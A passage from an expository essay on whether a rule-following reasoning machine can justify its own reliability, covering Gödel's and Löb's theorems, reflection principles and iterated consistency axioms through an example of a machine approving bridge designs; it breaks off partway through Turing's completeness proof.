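# Can a machine justify its own reliability? Proof, betting and trust in one's own reasoning

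## What would it mean for a machine to justify its own reliability?

A reasoner justifies its own reliability if it can use its own methods to give good grounds for thinking that the conclusions of those methods are true. Philosophers have long asked whether people can do this, because the case for trusting perception or memory tends to rest on more perception and memory. The question is more precise for a machine that reasons by fixed rules, because an engineer can write the rules down in full and mathematicians can prove theorems about what they yield. Some of those theorems, beginning with Kurt Gödel's of 1931, limit what such a machine can establish about itself. Probability theory bears on what the machine can do without proof, and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, bears on what counts as good grounds.

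Machine M is a program that lists the theorems of a formal system as its conclusions. A firm describes a bridge design to M with numbers for its dimensions, materials and loads, and defines "safe" in the same terms. After some hours, M lists the sentence that the design is safe. Is the fact that M has proved this a reason to build the bridge?

M can act on the last line of its proof as on any other theorem. But that M proved the sentence is a fact about M, and inferring from it that the design is safe requires a further premise: if M proves that the design is safe, then it is safe. In this report, a self-correctness principle is any principle of this kind, by which a reasoner asserts that its own conclusions are correct or stakes something on their being correct. The label is not standard. Logicians study the most exact examples under the name of reflection principles.

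It is debatable whether M needs the premise at all. The online essay *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* imagines an agent that considers replacing its deduction engine with a pseudo-random one to save energy. Given a choice between two boxes, the deduction engine would conclude that box B is deadly and box A holds a nickel. To decide in advance whether to keep the engine for such choices, the agent seems to need the general claim that if the engine ranks A above B, then A is better. A reader objected that the agent can keep the engine simply because it deduces that random choices would turn out badly. Its trust would then lie in how it uses the engine, and it would need no separate belief. The author replied that proving the engine useful amounts to proving the general claim. Still unconvinced, the reader asked why the agent can just deduce consequences when it picks a box, but must first prove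 its engine reliable when it chooses between deducing and guessing.

The objection holds for a single finished proof. Once M has listed "the design is safe", it can build the design without assessing its own reliability. But M may have to commit itself in advance, for example by letting a copy of itself approve the next hundred designs while M sees only the verdicts. M then knows that the copy has a proof for each design it approves, but M doesn't have the proofs themselves. To conclude that those designs are safe, M would need the conditional, which it lacks.

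### How M can prove things about M

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is then a finite sequence of formulas that a program can check line by line. M can run through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, keep the ones that pass the check, and print the last line of each. This lists every sentence the system proves, but it doesn't decide whether a given sentence is provable. If M has not yet printed a sentence, it may print it later or never, and no general method can determine which.

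M's system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A handful of axioms govern zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition and multiplication. To these PA adds an induction axiom for every formula φ:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀xφ(x)

If zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. This gives infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise each of them by its form.

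Engineers can describe the bridge in this language if they use a simulation that runs in discrete steps. "At every step n the stress stays below the limit" and "at some step n the swaying drops below the threshold" are then both sentences about whole numbers. No proof in PA can show whether the real steel matches those numbers, which has to be tested in a laboratory.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and PA has no way to refer to strings directly, so Gödel coded them as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* starts by giving each basic symbol its own number. Suppose 0 gets 1, the equals sign gets 2, and S, for "the successor of", gets 3. PA writes the false equation 0=1 as 0=S0, which becomes the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1. Using these as the exponents of the first four primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5³ × 7¹ = 15,750. Factoring 15,750 recovers the formula. Other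 schemes also work, as long as the translation is mechanical in both directions. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way.

A program can check whether x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. PA can express any relation between numbers that a program can check, and it can settle each particular case. "Some number codes a proof of φ" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ and read "φ is provable". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that the box is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the code number of φ and not φ itself. If M proves φ, it can also prove □φ by exhibiting the proof, but if M never proves φ, it may be unable to prove that it never will.

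### Consistent, sound, usually right, calibrated

"Reliable" can mean several properties, and a machine can have some of them without the others. M is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so M is consistent exactly when there is some sentence it does not prove, or equivalently, when it does not prove 0=1.

M is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Soundness brings consistency with it, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but the reverse fails. The logician Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gives the usual example: take PA and add the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If this led to a contradiction, PA could turn the argument round and prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for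 any consistent system of this strength. So the new system is consistent if PA is. It also proves a falsehood, namely that some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1. For each particular number it can prove that this one does not code such a proof, and no contradiction ever surfaces. (Someone who doubts that PA is consistent will find the example unconvincing, as Solovay grants; he adds that it works equally well with a far weaker arithmetic in place of PA.)

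A sound machine never reaches a false conclusion, so it cannot be usually wrong. A machine that is *usually right* may reach some false conclusions, but the phrase has no definite meaning until we specify which conclusions to count. Being usually right does not require consistency. A printed table of a thousand products that gives 7 × 8 once as 56 and once as 54, and has no other error, is right 999 times in a thousand but inconsistent. M could not contradict itself and stay usually right, because its rules would let it derive every sentence from the contradiction. Only a reasoner that does not draw every consequence of what it accepts can be both inconsistent and mostly correct. Consistency also does not guarantee being usually right. A program that prints only "2 is odd", "4 is odd" and "6 is odd" never contradicts itself but is always wrong.

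To be *calibrated*, a reasoner needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A reasoner with credence 0.8 in a sentence would buy or sell a bet for 0.8 if the bet pays 1 when the sentence is true. If the reasoner is calibrated, about 80% of the sentences it gives credence 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other level. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated without knowing how any toss will land. Someone who does a thousand sums correctly and gives each answer credence 0.6 is excellent at arithmetic but badly calibrated. M as described has no credences. If we treat it as giving credence 1 to each of its theorems, it is calibrated only if practically all of them are true, which is almost the same as being sound.

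A reasoner can be calibrated without having any view on whether it is. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* expresses the belief that one is calibrated as a condition on probabilities. For a sentence A, a time T and a credence p, the probability that the reasoner gives to "at T I give A credence p, and A is true" must equal p times the probability that it gives to "at T I give A credence p". Suppose a machine thinks it 50% likely that tomorrow it will give 0.8 to the design being safe. Then today it must give 0.4 to the claim that it will do so and the design is safe. The essay also includes a looser version, in which p may be off by 0.01 either way. One commenter on the essay objected that treating each sentence separately overlooks correlated errors. A machine that overrates one piece of evidence will probably overrate similar evidence, so a bridge whose safety depends on forty such judgements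 is riskier than forty separate credences suggest.

### The ladder of reflection principles

Of these properties, logicians have studied soundness most, since the box lets M's own language express a good part of it. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, describes reflection principles as translations of soundness into syntax, that is, into statements about symbols and proofs. They form a ladder. (Set theorists use the same name for the unrelated idea that some set resembles the whole universe of sets in a given respect. Only the proof-theoretic sense concerns M.)

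| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ¬□(0=1) | There is no proof of 0=1 |
| Local reflection | □φ → φ, for each sentence φ | If this sentence is provable, then it holds |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | For every number, if the formula is provable of it, then the formula holds of it |
| Global reflection | ∀y(Prov(y) → T(y)) | Every provable sentence is true |

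The bridge seemed to need local reflection, with "the design is safe" in place of φ. Local reflection is a scheme with infinitely many instances, one for each sentence φ. When φ is 0=1, the instance is □(0=1) → 0=1. PA refutes 0=1, so the consistency formula, ¬□(0=1), follows. As *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) remarks, this formula is local reflection applied to a falsehood.

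A system's consistency statement can be true even when some instances of local reflection are false. Solovay's system is consistent, so its consistency statement is true. But it proves the false sentence that PA is inconsistent, so the instance of local reflection for that sentence is false. A machine running on that system would be consistent but still wrong about some of what it proves.

Consistency guarantees more than this suggests, however. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, note that it is equivalent to reflection restricted to simple universal sentences, which attribute some easily checked property to every number. Suppose M proves that the stress stays below the limit at every step, but the stress actually exceeds it at step 9,000. M can prove that too, by plain calculation, so it has contradicted itself. If "safe" means that nothing goes wrong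 at any step, then, a consistent M is right whenever it proves safety, and the firm need not ask for soundness. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for "At some step the swaying drops below the threshold". If that claim is false, checking a step rules out only that step, and a consistent machine can still maintain that the right one lies further ahead. How much self-trust M needs therefore depends on what it is supposed to be right about.

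The rung above the local scheme replaces the sentence φ by a formula with a variable. Inside the box, φ(x) means the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into the formula. Uniform reflection includes local reflection, because a sentence is just a formula whose variable does no work. What it adds is generality. The local scheme gives M one conditional for step 0, another for step 1, and so on, each on its own, while the uniform scheme covers all steps in a single statement. Kolmakov gives an equivalent form that brings out the gain:

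∀x□φ(x) → ∀xφ(x)

Under uniform reflection, if M can prove that for each step there is a proof that the bridge holds at that step, it may conclude that the bridge holds at every step. Łełyk and Nicolai report that uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection. The difference is hard to see if one considers only ordinary numbers, each of which has a numeral. But PA's axioms also hold in structures with further elements, larger than every ordinary number, and nothing M can prove rules these out. Kolmakov observes that uniform reflection reduces to the local scheme if the variable ranges only over elements with ordinary numerals.

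Even the uniform scheme is an infinite list of sentences. The natural way to express soundness is one sentence, "everything provable is true", but M's language cannot express it. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. Pudlák (2020) notes in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that arithmetic can define truth for classes of sentences of limited complexity, but these definitions do not combine into one that covers every sentence. Global reflection therefore needs a new symbol, T for "true", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) adds that T needs axioms of its own. Without them, T could mean "is a sentence", and the principle would hold trivially because everything provable is a sentence. The usual axioms fix T for simple equations and then for more complex sentences: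 a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, a conjunction when both its parts are, and a universal sentence when all its instances are.

With these axioms, T(φ(x)) is equivalent to φ(x) for each formula of arithmetic, so global reflection implies every instance of uniform reflection, and more. We can add uniform reflection for PA to PA, then add uniform reflection for the enlarged system, and so on. Global reflection and the truth axioms together prove exactly the sentences of arithmetic that can be proved after some finite number of these steps.

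The truth axioms alone prove no new arithmetic. But if induction also applies to formulas that contain T, global reflection for PA becomes a theorem. The proof is the obvious one. The axioms of PA are true and its rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true, by induction on the length of proofs. This proof requires a system larger than PA, so a machine that reasoned in that system would have justified M's reliability but not its own.

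Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that the formula ¬□(0=1) and the claim that PA is consistent are not equivalent in PA, contrary to a common assumption. He identifies the claim with a series of sentences that is weaker in PA than the single formula. If he is right, a limit on proving the formula is not automatically a limit on proving consistency as he understands it.

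### Proving, assuming and betting

M can relate to any of these principles in different ways. The most demanding is to *prove* the principle from its existing axioms. A consistent M mostly can't do this, since by Löb's theorem it can prove □φ → φ only where it can already prove φ. And because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own consistency, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that even if a consistent system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to think the system consistent.

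M can *assume* a principle by taking it as a new axiom, but this changes the machine. Marchal (2007), in *About Torkel Franzen's Book*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A machine that adds an axiom asserting the consistency of its current system becomes a new, stronger machine. If the axiom is instead meant to assert the consistency of the system that includes the axiom itself, the machine becomes inconsistent.

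Or M can *bet* on a principle, for example by giving it a credence of 0.99 and acting at the corresponding odds, without asserting it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Paul Christiano's work as starting from the idea that a system should assign probabilities to statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A bet can be reasonable when an assertion would not be, but the choice of 0.99 still has to be explained.

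This raises the question of what M would need in order to be in the right. Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* surveys the work of Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright, who distinguish justification from entitlement. Having a justification means having a reason, such as evidence or an argument, while an entitlement is a right to rely on something without one. Perhaps M is entitled to its rules of inference in this sense, because nobody can reason without relying on some rules. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the worry that Wright's version makes it too easy to turn a bare entitlement into a justification. M might accept without a reason that its proofs are sound, notice that it has proved the design safe, and so gain what looks like an earned reason to believe in its own good record.

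A machine can also know something about a machine without knowing that it is true of itself. M's proofs using the box are all third-person, because they rely on a description of M's axioms that any other reasoner could use equally well. Marchal (2005) points out in *Re: Lobian Machine* that the "I" in "if I am consistent, then I cannot prove that I am consistent" is a third-person form of self-reference. The first-person standpoint belongs to the reasoner who is using the rules and recognises the described machine as itself. M could prove that the program with a certain code number never outputs a falsehood, but if M did not know that it was that program, the proof would give it no reason to trust itself.

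Whatever its grounds, M may proceed on more trust than they support. We can provisionally call trust "faith" to the extent that it exceeds the reasons one can give for it. By this definition, an entitlement also licenses faith, because its holder need not have reasons to give. Anyone who finds this unfair to entitlement has a reason to want a better definition.

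## Why can a consistent machine not prove that it is correct?

If M could prove a self-correctness principle from its own axioms, it could rely on the principle without trusting anything new. The weakest such principle is the lowest rung of the ladder, the consistency formula ¬□(0=1). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system doesn't prove the formula that expresses its own consistency, provided that the system contains enough arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms. PA contains more than enough arithmetic. The higher rungs all imply consistency, so M can't prove any of them in full either.

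Gödel only outlined a proof. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed one in 1939, and in 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem that includes Gödel's as a special case. Löb's theorem also shows exactly which instances of local reflection M can prove.

### Three conditions on the box

Löb's proof uses only three facts about □, which logicians call the provability conditions:

- C1: If M proves φ, then M proves □φ.
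- C2: M proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- C3: M proves □φ → □□φ.

C1 holds because M can exhibit its proof of φ and check it. For C2, we can write a proof of φ → χ, followed by a proof of φ, and add χ as a last line. This gives a proof of χ, and PA can carry out this reasoning about the code numbers. For C3, M itself must prove C1, so it isn't enough for us to see that M can always verify its own proofs. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, establishing C3 for PA takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

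The proof also needs a sentence that is equivalent to a statement about its own code number. Let A be any property of numbers that arithmetic can express, and consider the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code has property A". If we put the formula's own code in for x, we get a sentence, D. D is about the sentence produced by that same substitution, which is D itself. M can prove that D is equivalent to the statement that D's code has property A. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the phrase "says of itself" to describe D, because the lemma guarantees only that D and the statement about its code have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

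### Löb's theorem, line by line

The theorem is that if M proves □φ → φ, then M proves φ. To prove this, we assume that M proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. M can then reason as follows.

| Line | M proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
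| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | from 2 by C1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | from 3 by C2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 4 by C2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | C3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | from 10 by C1 |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for every φ, true or false, and show only that if M could prove ψ, it could prove φ. Line 8 uses M's trust in itself to move from "φ is provable" to φ. This gives line 9, which is equivalent to ψ, so M has proved ψ and can go on to prove φ. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this with Curry's paradox, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" and seems to prove that he does. Löb's proof uses "provable" instead of "true".

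The converse of the theorem is trivial. If M proves φ, it can also prove ψ → φ for any sentence ψ, including □φ. So M can prove □φ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it can prove.

Let φ be "the design is safe", and suppose that M could prove "if I prove that the design is safe, then it is safe" before looking at the design. M could then use the twelve lines to prove that the design is safe. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the design, such as its steel or loads, so if M could prove the same conditional for every design, it would approve every design, including unsafe ones.

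The trouble arises even for true sentences. A Goodstein sequence starts with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Then we replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time before returning to 0, after a number of steps that has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, using methods that go beyond PA, and Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. Let φ be Goodstein's theorem. Then □φ → φ is true because φ is true, but M can't prove this implication.

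Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0=1. The consistency formula is equivalent to local reflection for that sentence, □(0=1) → 0=1. If M proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0=1. So a machine of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Löb's argument applies to any property that satisfies the three conditions, even one unrelated to proof. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example "x is the code of a sentence". Löb's theorem is obvious for this property. If M proves "if φ is a sentence, then φ", then M proves φ, because it can also prove that φ is a sentence. M can also prove its own "consistency" if we define provability in certain artificial ways that violate the conditions.

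### What M can still prove about itself

M can prove Gödel's theorem about itself. Löb's theorem has a version that PA proves, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. With 0=1 for φ, this amounts to "if I can prove that I am consistent, then I can prove 0=1". Turned round, it is

¬□(0=1) → ¬□¬□(0=1)

or "if I am consistent, I cannot prove it". M has the whole conditional as a theorem and lacks only the "if" part.

Gödel's original proof used a sentence G that is provably equivalent to ¬□G. In *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2005), Raatikainen argues that we have just as much reason to believe G as to believe that M is consistent, because M can prove that G holds exactly if M is consistent. He is replying to popular accounts that call G "true but unprovable", as if we could see further than M and simply see that G is true. He recalls a system that the philosopher W. V. Quine published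 in 1940, in a book that ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for that system. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, which meant that its Gödel sentence was false and, like every other sentence, provable in the system.

M can also prove that each finite part of its axioms is consistent. The lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* explain that, for every sentence φ, PA proves that if φ is true, then φ is consistent. Join any finite number of PA's axioms into one sentence with "and". M can prove that sentence, so it can prove that those axioms never lead to a contradiction. These separate proofs don't let M conclude that all its axioms together are consistent. A proof of 0=1 could use only finitely many axioms, but to rule out every such proof, M would need a single proof that every finite part is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem there isn't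 one. The separate proofs also offer limited reassurance, because once a part contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply to it, M has to use axioms from outside that part to prove it consistent.

Even if M could prove its own consistency, that would not show that M is correct, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Solovay's system, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, since any PA-proof of 0=1 would also be a proof in the larger system. *Gödel on the net*, a set of web pages by the logician Torkel Franzén on common misuses of the theorem, gives an example from more ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. As far as logic goes, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, could be consistent and still prove that some even number is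 an exception, even though the conjecture is true.

### What would a proof have been worth?

An inconsistent system proves everything, as Franzén notes in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, so a proof from M of its own consistency would reassure nobody. An inconsistent system is certain to contain such a proof, while a consistent one, if we knew nothing of Gödel's theorem, might not. The proof could therefore never make it more likely that the system is consistent. Given Gödel's theorem, it shows that the system is inconsistent, so the firm should switch M off if it ever prints ¬□(0=1).

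The theorem rules out useful proofs as well as worthless ones. A proof of M's consistency that used only a small and uncontroversial part of M's axioms would have been informative, because we could trust that part on independent grounds. Hilbert had hoped to secure the whole of mathematics in this way, using elementary reasoning about strings of symbols to prove that strong systems are consistent. But if M can't prove its consistency with all its axioms, it can't do so with some of them.

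Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel’s Second Theorem*, attributes to Evert Beth and Paul Cohen a more sceptical reading of the theorem, on which any proof that a system is consistent must use premises that are more doubtful than those of any proof within the system. If so, no proof could remove a real doubt about M. Detlefsen argues that this reading is wrong about PA. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and for some that are too long or obscure to assess separately, our only reason to accept them is that they have the right form. We can be no more confident in such an axiom than in the claim that all axioms of that form are true, so a finite part of PA that contains it is already as doubtful as the whole of PA. PA proves that this part is consistent from a finite set of its own axioms, so the claim that the part is consistent is no more doubtful than those axioms. Detlefsen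 takes the consistency of the part to be as doubtful as the consistency of PA, and concludes that "PA is consistent" is no more doubtful than the premises of some ordinary proof in PA.

The second-to-last step looks weak. If the induction axioms led to a contradiction, it might take several of them together to produce it, and the part that Detlefsen picks out could still be consistent. The consistency of that part then seems a safer bet than the consistency of PA. He also admits that the proof his argument provides is trivial, since its only premise is "PA is consistent", which nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept. His more modest point still holds. The theorem is about what follows from what, and Beth and Cohen don't supply the further argument needed to get from there to what is doubtful.

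Franzén replies similarly to the claim that we can never know that mathematics is consistent. The claim follows if we can't know any arithmetical sentence that ZFC doesn't prove, but he sees no obvious reason to accept that premise. We could equally take the consistency of ZFC as an example of something we know but can't prove in ZFC. He concedes that most mathematicians will probably never regard any argument for the consistency of ZFC as definitive, since ZFC already covers all the reasoning they find unproblematic. The case for the consistency of M's system is stronger. Raatikainen calls the evidence that elementary arithmetic is consistent overwhelming, but M can't turn this evidence of ours into a theorem.

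### The same trouble for knowledge and belief

If we can know that PA is consistent and M can't prove it, perhaps only formal systems have this problem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind is not a machine. If his mind were a machine, he reasoned, the mathematical sentences he accepts would form a system like M's. But he could follow Gödel's reasoning to see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, so he would accept a sentence that the system can't prove.

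Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a 2025 blog post, objects that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge and belief. He starts with the knower paradox, a version of which the medieval logician Thomas Bradwardine discussed. Suppose we add a predicate K to the language of arithmetic, with K(φ) for "I know φ". Like the box, K applies to the code of φ. What I know is true, so we accept K(φ) → φ for every φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence θ that is provably equivalent to ¬K(θ). If K(θ) holds, then θ is true, and so ¬K(θ) holds. This proves ¬K(θ), and therefore θ. The proof uses only arithmetic and the principle that what I know is true. I seem to know both, so I should know θ, which contradicts ¬K(θ).

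This argument doesn't require my knowledge to be mechanical, or even require me to know what I know. Richard Montague gave a general form of the result in 1963. Any system that contains some basic arithmetic and a predicate K is inconsistent if it proves K(φ) → φ for every φ and proves K(φ) whenever it proves φ. Provability in PA doesn't lead to this inconsistency because PA doesn't prove □φ → φ for every φ. Knowledge, as we ordinarily think of it, seems to meet both conditions.

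A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested in April 2026 that θ is too long and complicated for a human being to grasp, so we never come to know it. The commenter admitted that the paradox would return for a cleverer being. Another comment that month raised a more serious objection, that the paradox may be about truth. If we replace "I know φ" with "φ is true and the sky is blue", which also implies φ, the same steps produce a sentence that is true but not "true and such that the sky is blue". It follows that the sky is not blue. Since the same reasoning leads to this absurd conclusion without mentioning knowledge, the paradox probably depends little on anything special about knowledge.

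Schwarz accepts that the problem with knowledge may come from truth. Partly for that reason, he also gives an argument about belief, which doesn't imply truth. Let B(φ) mean that I believe φ, and let BC(φ) mean that φ follows in PA from finitely many sentences that I believe. If a program can list my beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then BC satisfies the provability conditions and Gödel's theorem applies. So I don't believe the formula ¬BC(0=1), which expresses that my beliefs don't lead to a contradiction, and it doesn't follow from my beliefs.

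So far this is the same problem M faced. If no program can list my beliefs, the usual proof of C3 fails. Schwarz instead assumes self-awareness, meaning that whenever I believe something, I believe that I believe it. Suppose that φ follows from my beliefs A₁ to Aₙ. By the assumption, I also believe B(A₁) to B(Aₙ). PA can check the proof of φ from A₁ to Aₙ. So "φ follows from things I believe" itself follows from things I believe, which is what C3 requires. This reasoning takes place in PA plus the assumption, so the assumption must be true of me and I must also accept it. Schwarz concludes that even a mind that is not a machine can't consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent, as long as it is aware of what it believes. He suspects that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, as many think our concept of truth is.

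The conclusion goes further than the proof. In April 2026 a commenter pointed out that believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not the same as believing the formula ¬BC(0=1). Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0=0 can also believe, correctly, that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. The formula is still not among her beliefs, just as the theorem requires. To support the conclusion, Schwarz would have to assume that anyone who believes their mathematical beliefs are consistent also believes the formula. The commenter thought this implausible for reasons that have nothing to do with Gödel. If someone has finitely many arithmetical beliefs, the obvious way to write B is as a list of their code numbers. A formula containing that list normally has a larger code than any number on it, so it can't be one of the beliefs listed.

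Schwarz conceded the gap two days later. He still suspects a real paradox, and finds it odd in itself that the formula can't follow from what one believes. That weaker result stands, and it is surprising because one might expect a careful reasoner's beliefs to support the claim that they are consistent. But people can still believe that they are consistent, as long as the belief is not a sentence of arithmetic about the codes of their beliefs. M can't do this, because all its conclusions are sentences of arithmetic.

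## What happens if a machine simply assumes its own correctness?

Since M can't prove that it is consistent, its designers might add its consistency as an axiom. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because an axiom needs no proof. M becomes stronger if the axiom says only that its old system is consistent, but inconsistent if the axiom says that the new system, including the axiom itself, is consistent.

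### An axiom about the system that contains it

The diagonal lemma lets us write an axiom that covers itself, a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "PA with R as an extra axiom is consistent". Suppose the designers add R. M now reasons in PA + R, and it can derive from R that PA + R is consistent. A program can still recognise M's axioms, and they still include enough arithmetic, so Gödel's second theorem applies. Since M proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, and for every bridge design it will eventually list both that the design is safe and that it is not.

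Löb's theorem gives the same result by a shorter route. PA + R is consistent exactly if PA doesn't refute R, so PA proves that R is equivalent to ¬□¬R. PA therefore proves □¬R → ¬R, and by Löb's theorem it proves ¬R. The designers have added a sentence that M could already refute. A higher rung of the ladder doesn't help, because every rung implies consistency.

Marchal's distinction between the two kinds of axiom comes from an exchange in July 2007, when a member of a mailing list asked him what was wrong with a book of Franzén's that he admired. Franzén had written that a system can't even postulate its own consistency. Marchal replied that this is true only if the machine asserts its consistency "globally", for the system that includes the assertion. A machine can still assert it "locally", for the system it had before. He guessed that Franzén meant the global assertion. If so, they agree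 on the theorems and disagree only about what to call a machine's "own" consistency. Franzén's usage seems safer, because once M adds the local axiom, it no longer runs on the system that the axiom is about.

### An axiom about the earlier system

Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA with the extra axiom ¬□(0=1), where □ still means provability in PA. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so the new axiom is true. The rules of inference preserve truth, so T₁ is sound too. The same argument works if we add local or uniform reflection for PA instead.

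A machine that is consistent but wrong about something can become inconsistent by adding a true statement about its earlier self. For example, Solovay's system, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, is consistent but proves that it isn't. Adding the true axiom that Solovay's system is consistent therefore produces a contradiction.

If PA is sound, the firm gains something from this move. It wanted a copy of M to approve the next hundred designs while M saw only the verdicts. If "safe" means that the stress stays below the limit at every step, the claim is a simple universal sentence and the consistency of PA is enough. A machine running on T₁ can then infer that a design is safe from the old M's approval. If "safe" means that the swaying drops below the threshold at some step, the machine needs local reflection for PA.

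Adding uniform reflection to PA is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence from that number reaches 0. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. With uniform reflection, it follows that all the sequences reach 0, which PA alone cannot prove.

Marchal points out that the new machine also has shorter proofs of many things the old one could prove. One example is the sentence that no PA-proof of 0=1 has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. If PA is consistent, it can prove this by checking every shorter string. T₁ proves it from the new axiom in a few lines.

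But the new axiom is only about proofs from PA's axioms. Proofs in T₁ can also use the new axiom, and ¬□(0=1) doesn't rule out that one of these ends in 0=1. To state that T₁ is consistent, we need another box, for provability in T₁, and by Gödel's theorem T₁ can't prove that statement if T₁ is consistent. So the firm can let the new machine rely on copies of the old M, but if it replaces those copies with copies of the new machine, the original problem returns.

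The step also provides no evidence that PA is consistent, since T₁ takes this as a premise. (Whether anyone who accepts PA is already committed to that premise is a separate question.)

### Repeating the step

The designers can repeat this step. T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, T₃ is T₂ plus the axiom that T₂ is consistent, and so on. They can also combine the axioms of all these systems into one system, T_ω. A proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₙ. T_ω is therefore consistent if every Tₙ is. But T_ω can't prove its own consistency, so the designers can add that as an axiom to get T_{ω+1}.

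The subscripts are ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and later by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Some ordinals, such as ω+1, come directly after another one. Others, such as ω and ω·2, are limits, and at those stages we collect the axioms of all earlier stages.

M's language, however, has no symbols for ordinals. To write "T_ω is consistent" in arithmetic, the designers need a description of T_ω's axioms, in practice a program that lists them. The standard solution is Stephen Kleene's system of names for ordinals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* sets out. The number 0 names the ordinal 0. If a names an ordinal, 2^a names the next one. If program number e outputs an endless series of names for larger and larger ordinals, each extending the one before, then 3·5^e names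 their limit.

The trouble comes from the names of limits. To know that 3·5^e is a genuine name, you have to know what a program will output on infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide this in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives an example of a bad name, in which the first output of program e is 2^(3·5^e), the name for the stage directly after the limit of the program's own outputs. The system at that stage contains the axiom that the limit system is consistent. But the limit system collects the axioms of all the stages the program outputs, including this one. The limit system therefore contains an axiom asserting its own consistency and is inconsistent, just like PA + R.

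### Turing's completeness theorem

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked whether such a sequence could make up for incompleteness, so that every true sentence of a suitable kind is provable at some stage. He showed that it could for simple universal sentences, and that stage ω+1 is always enough. A machine that keeps assuming the consistency of its past systems would then seem able to prove that any safe bridge is safe, if "safe" means that the stress stays below the limit at every step.

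The proof uses a program that refers to its own number, e. On input n, the program checks the stress at every step up to n. If the stress is below the limit each time, the program outputs Kleene's name for n. Otherwise, it outputs 2^(3·5^e).

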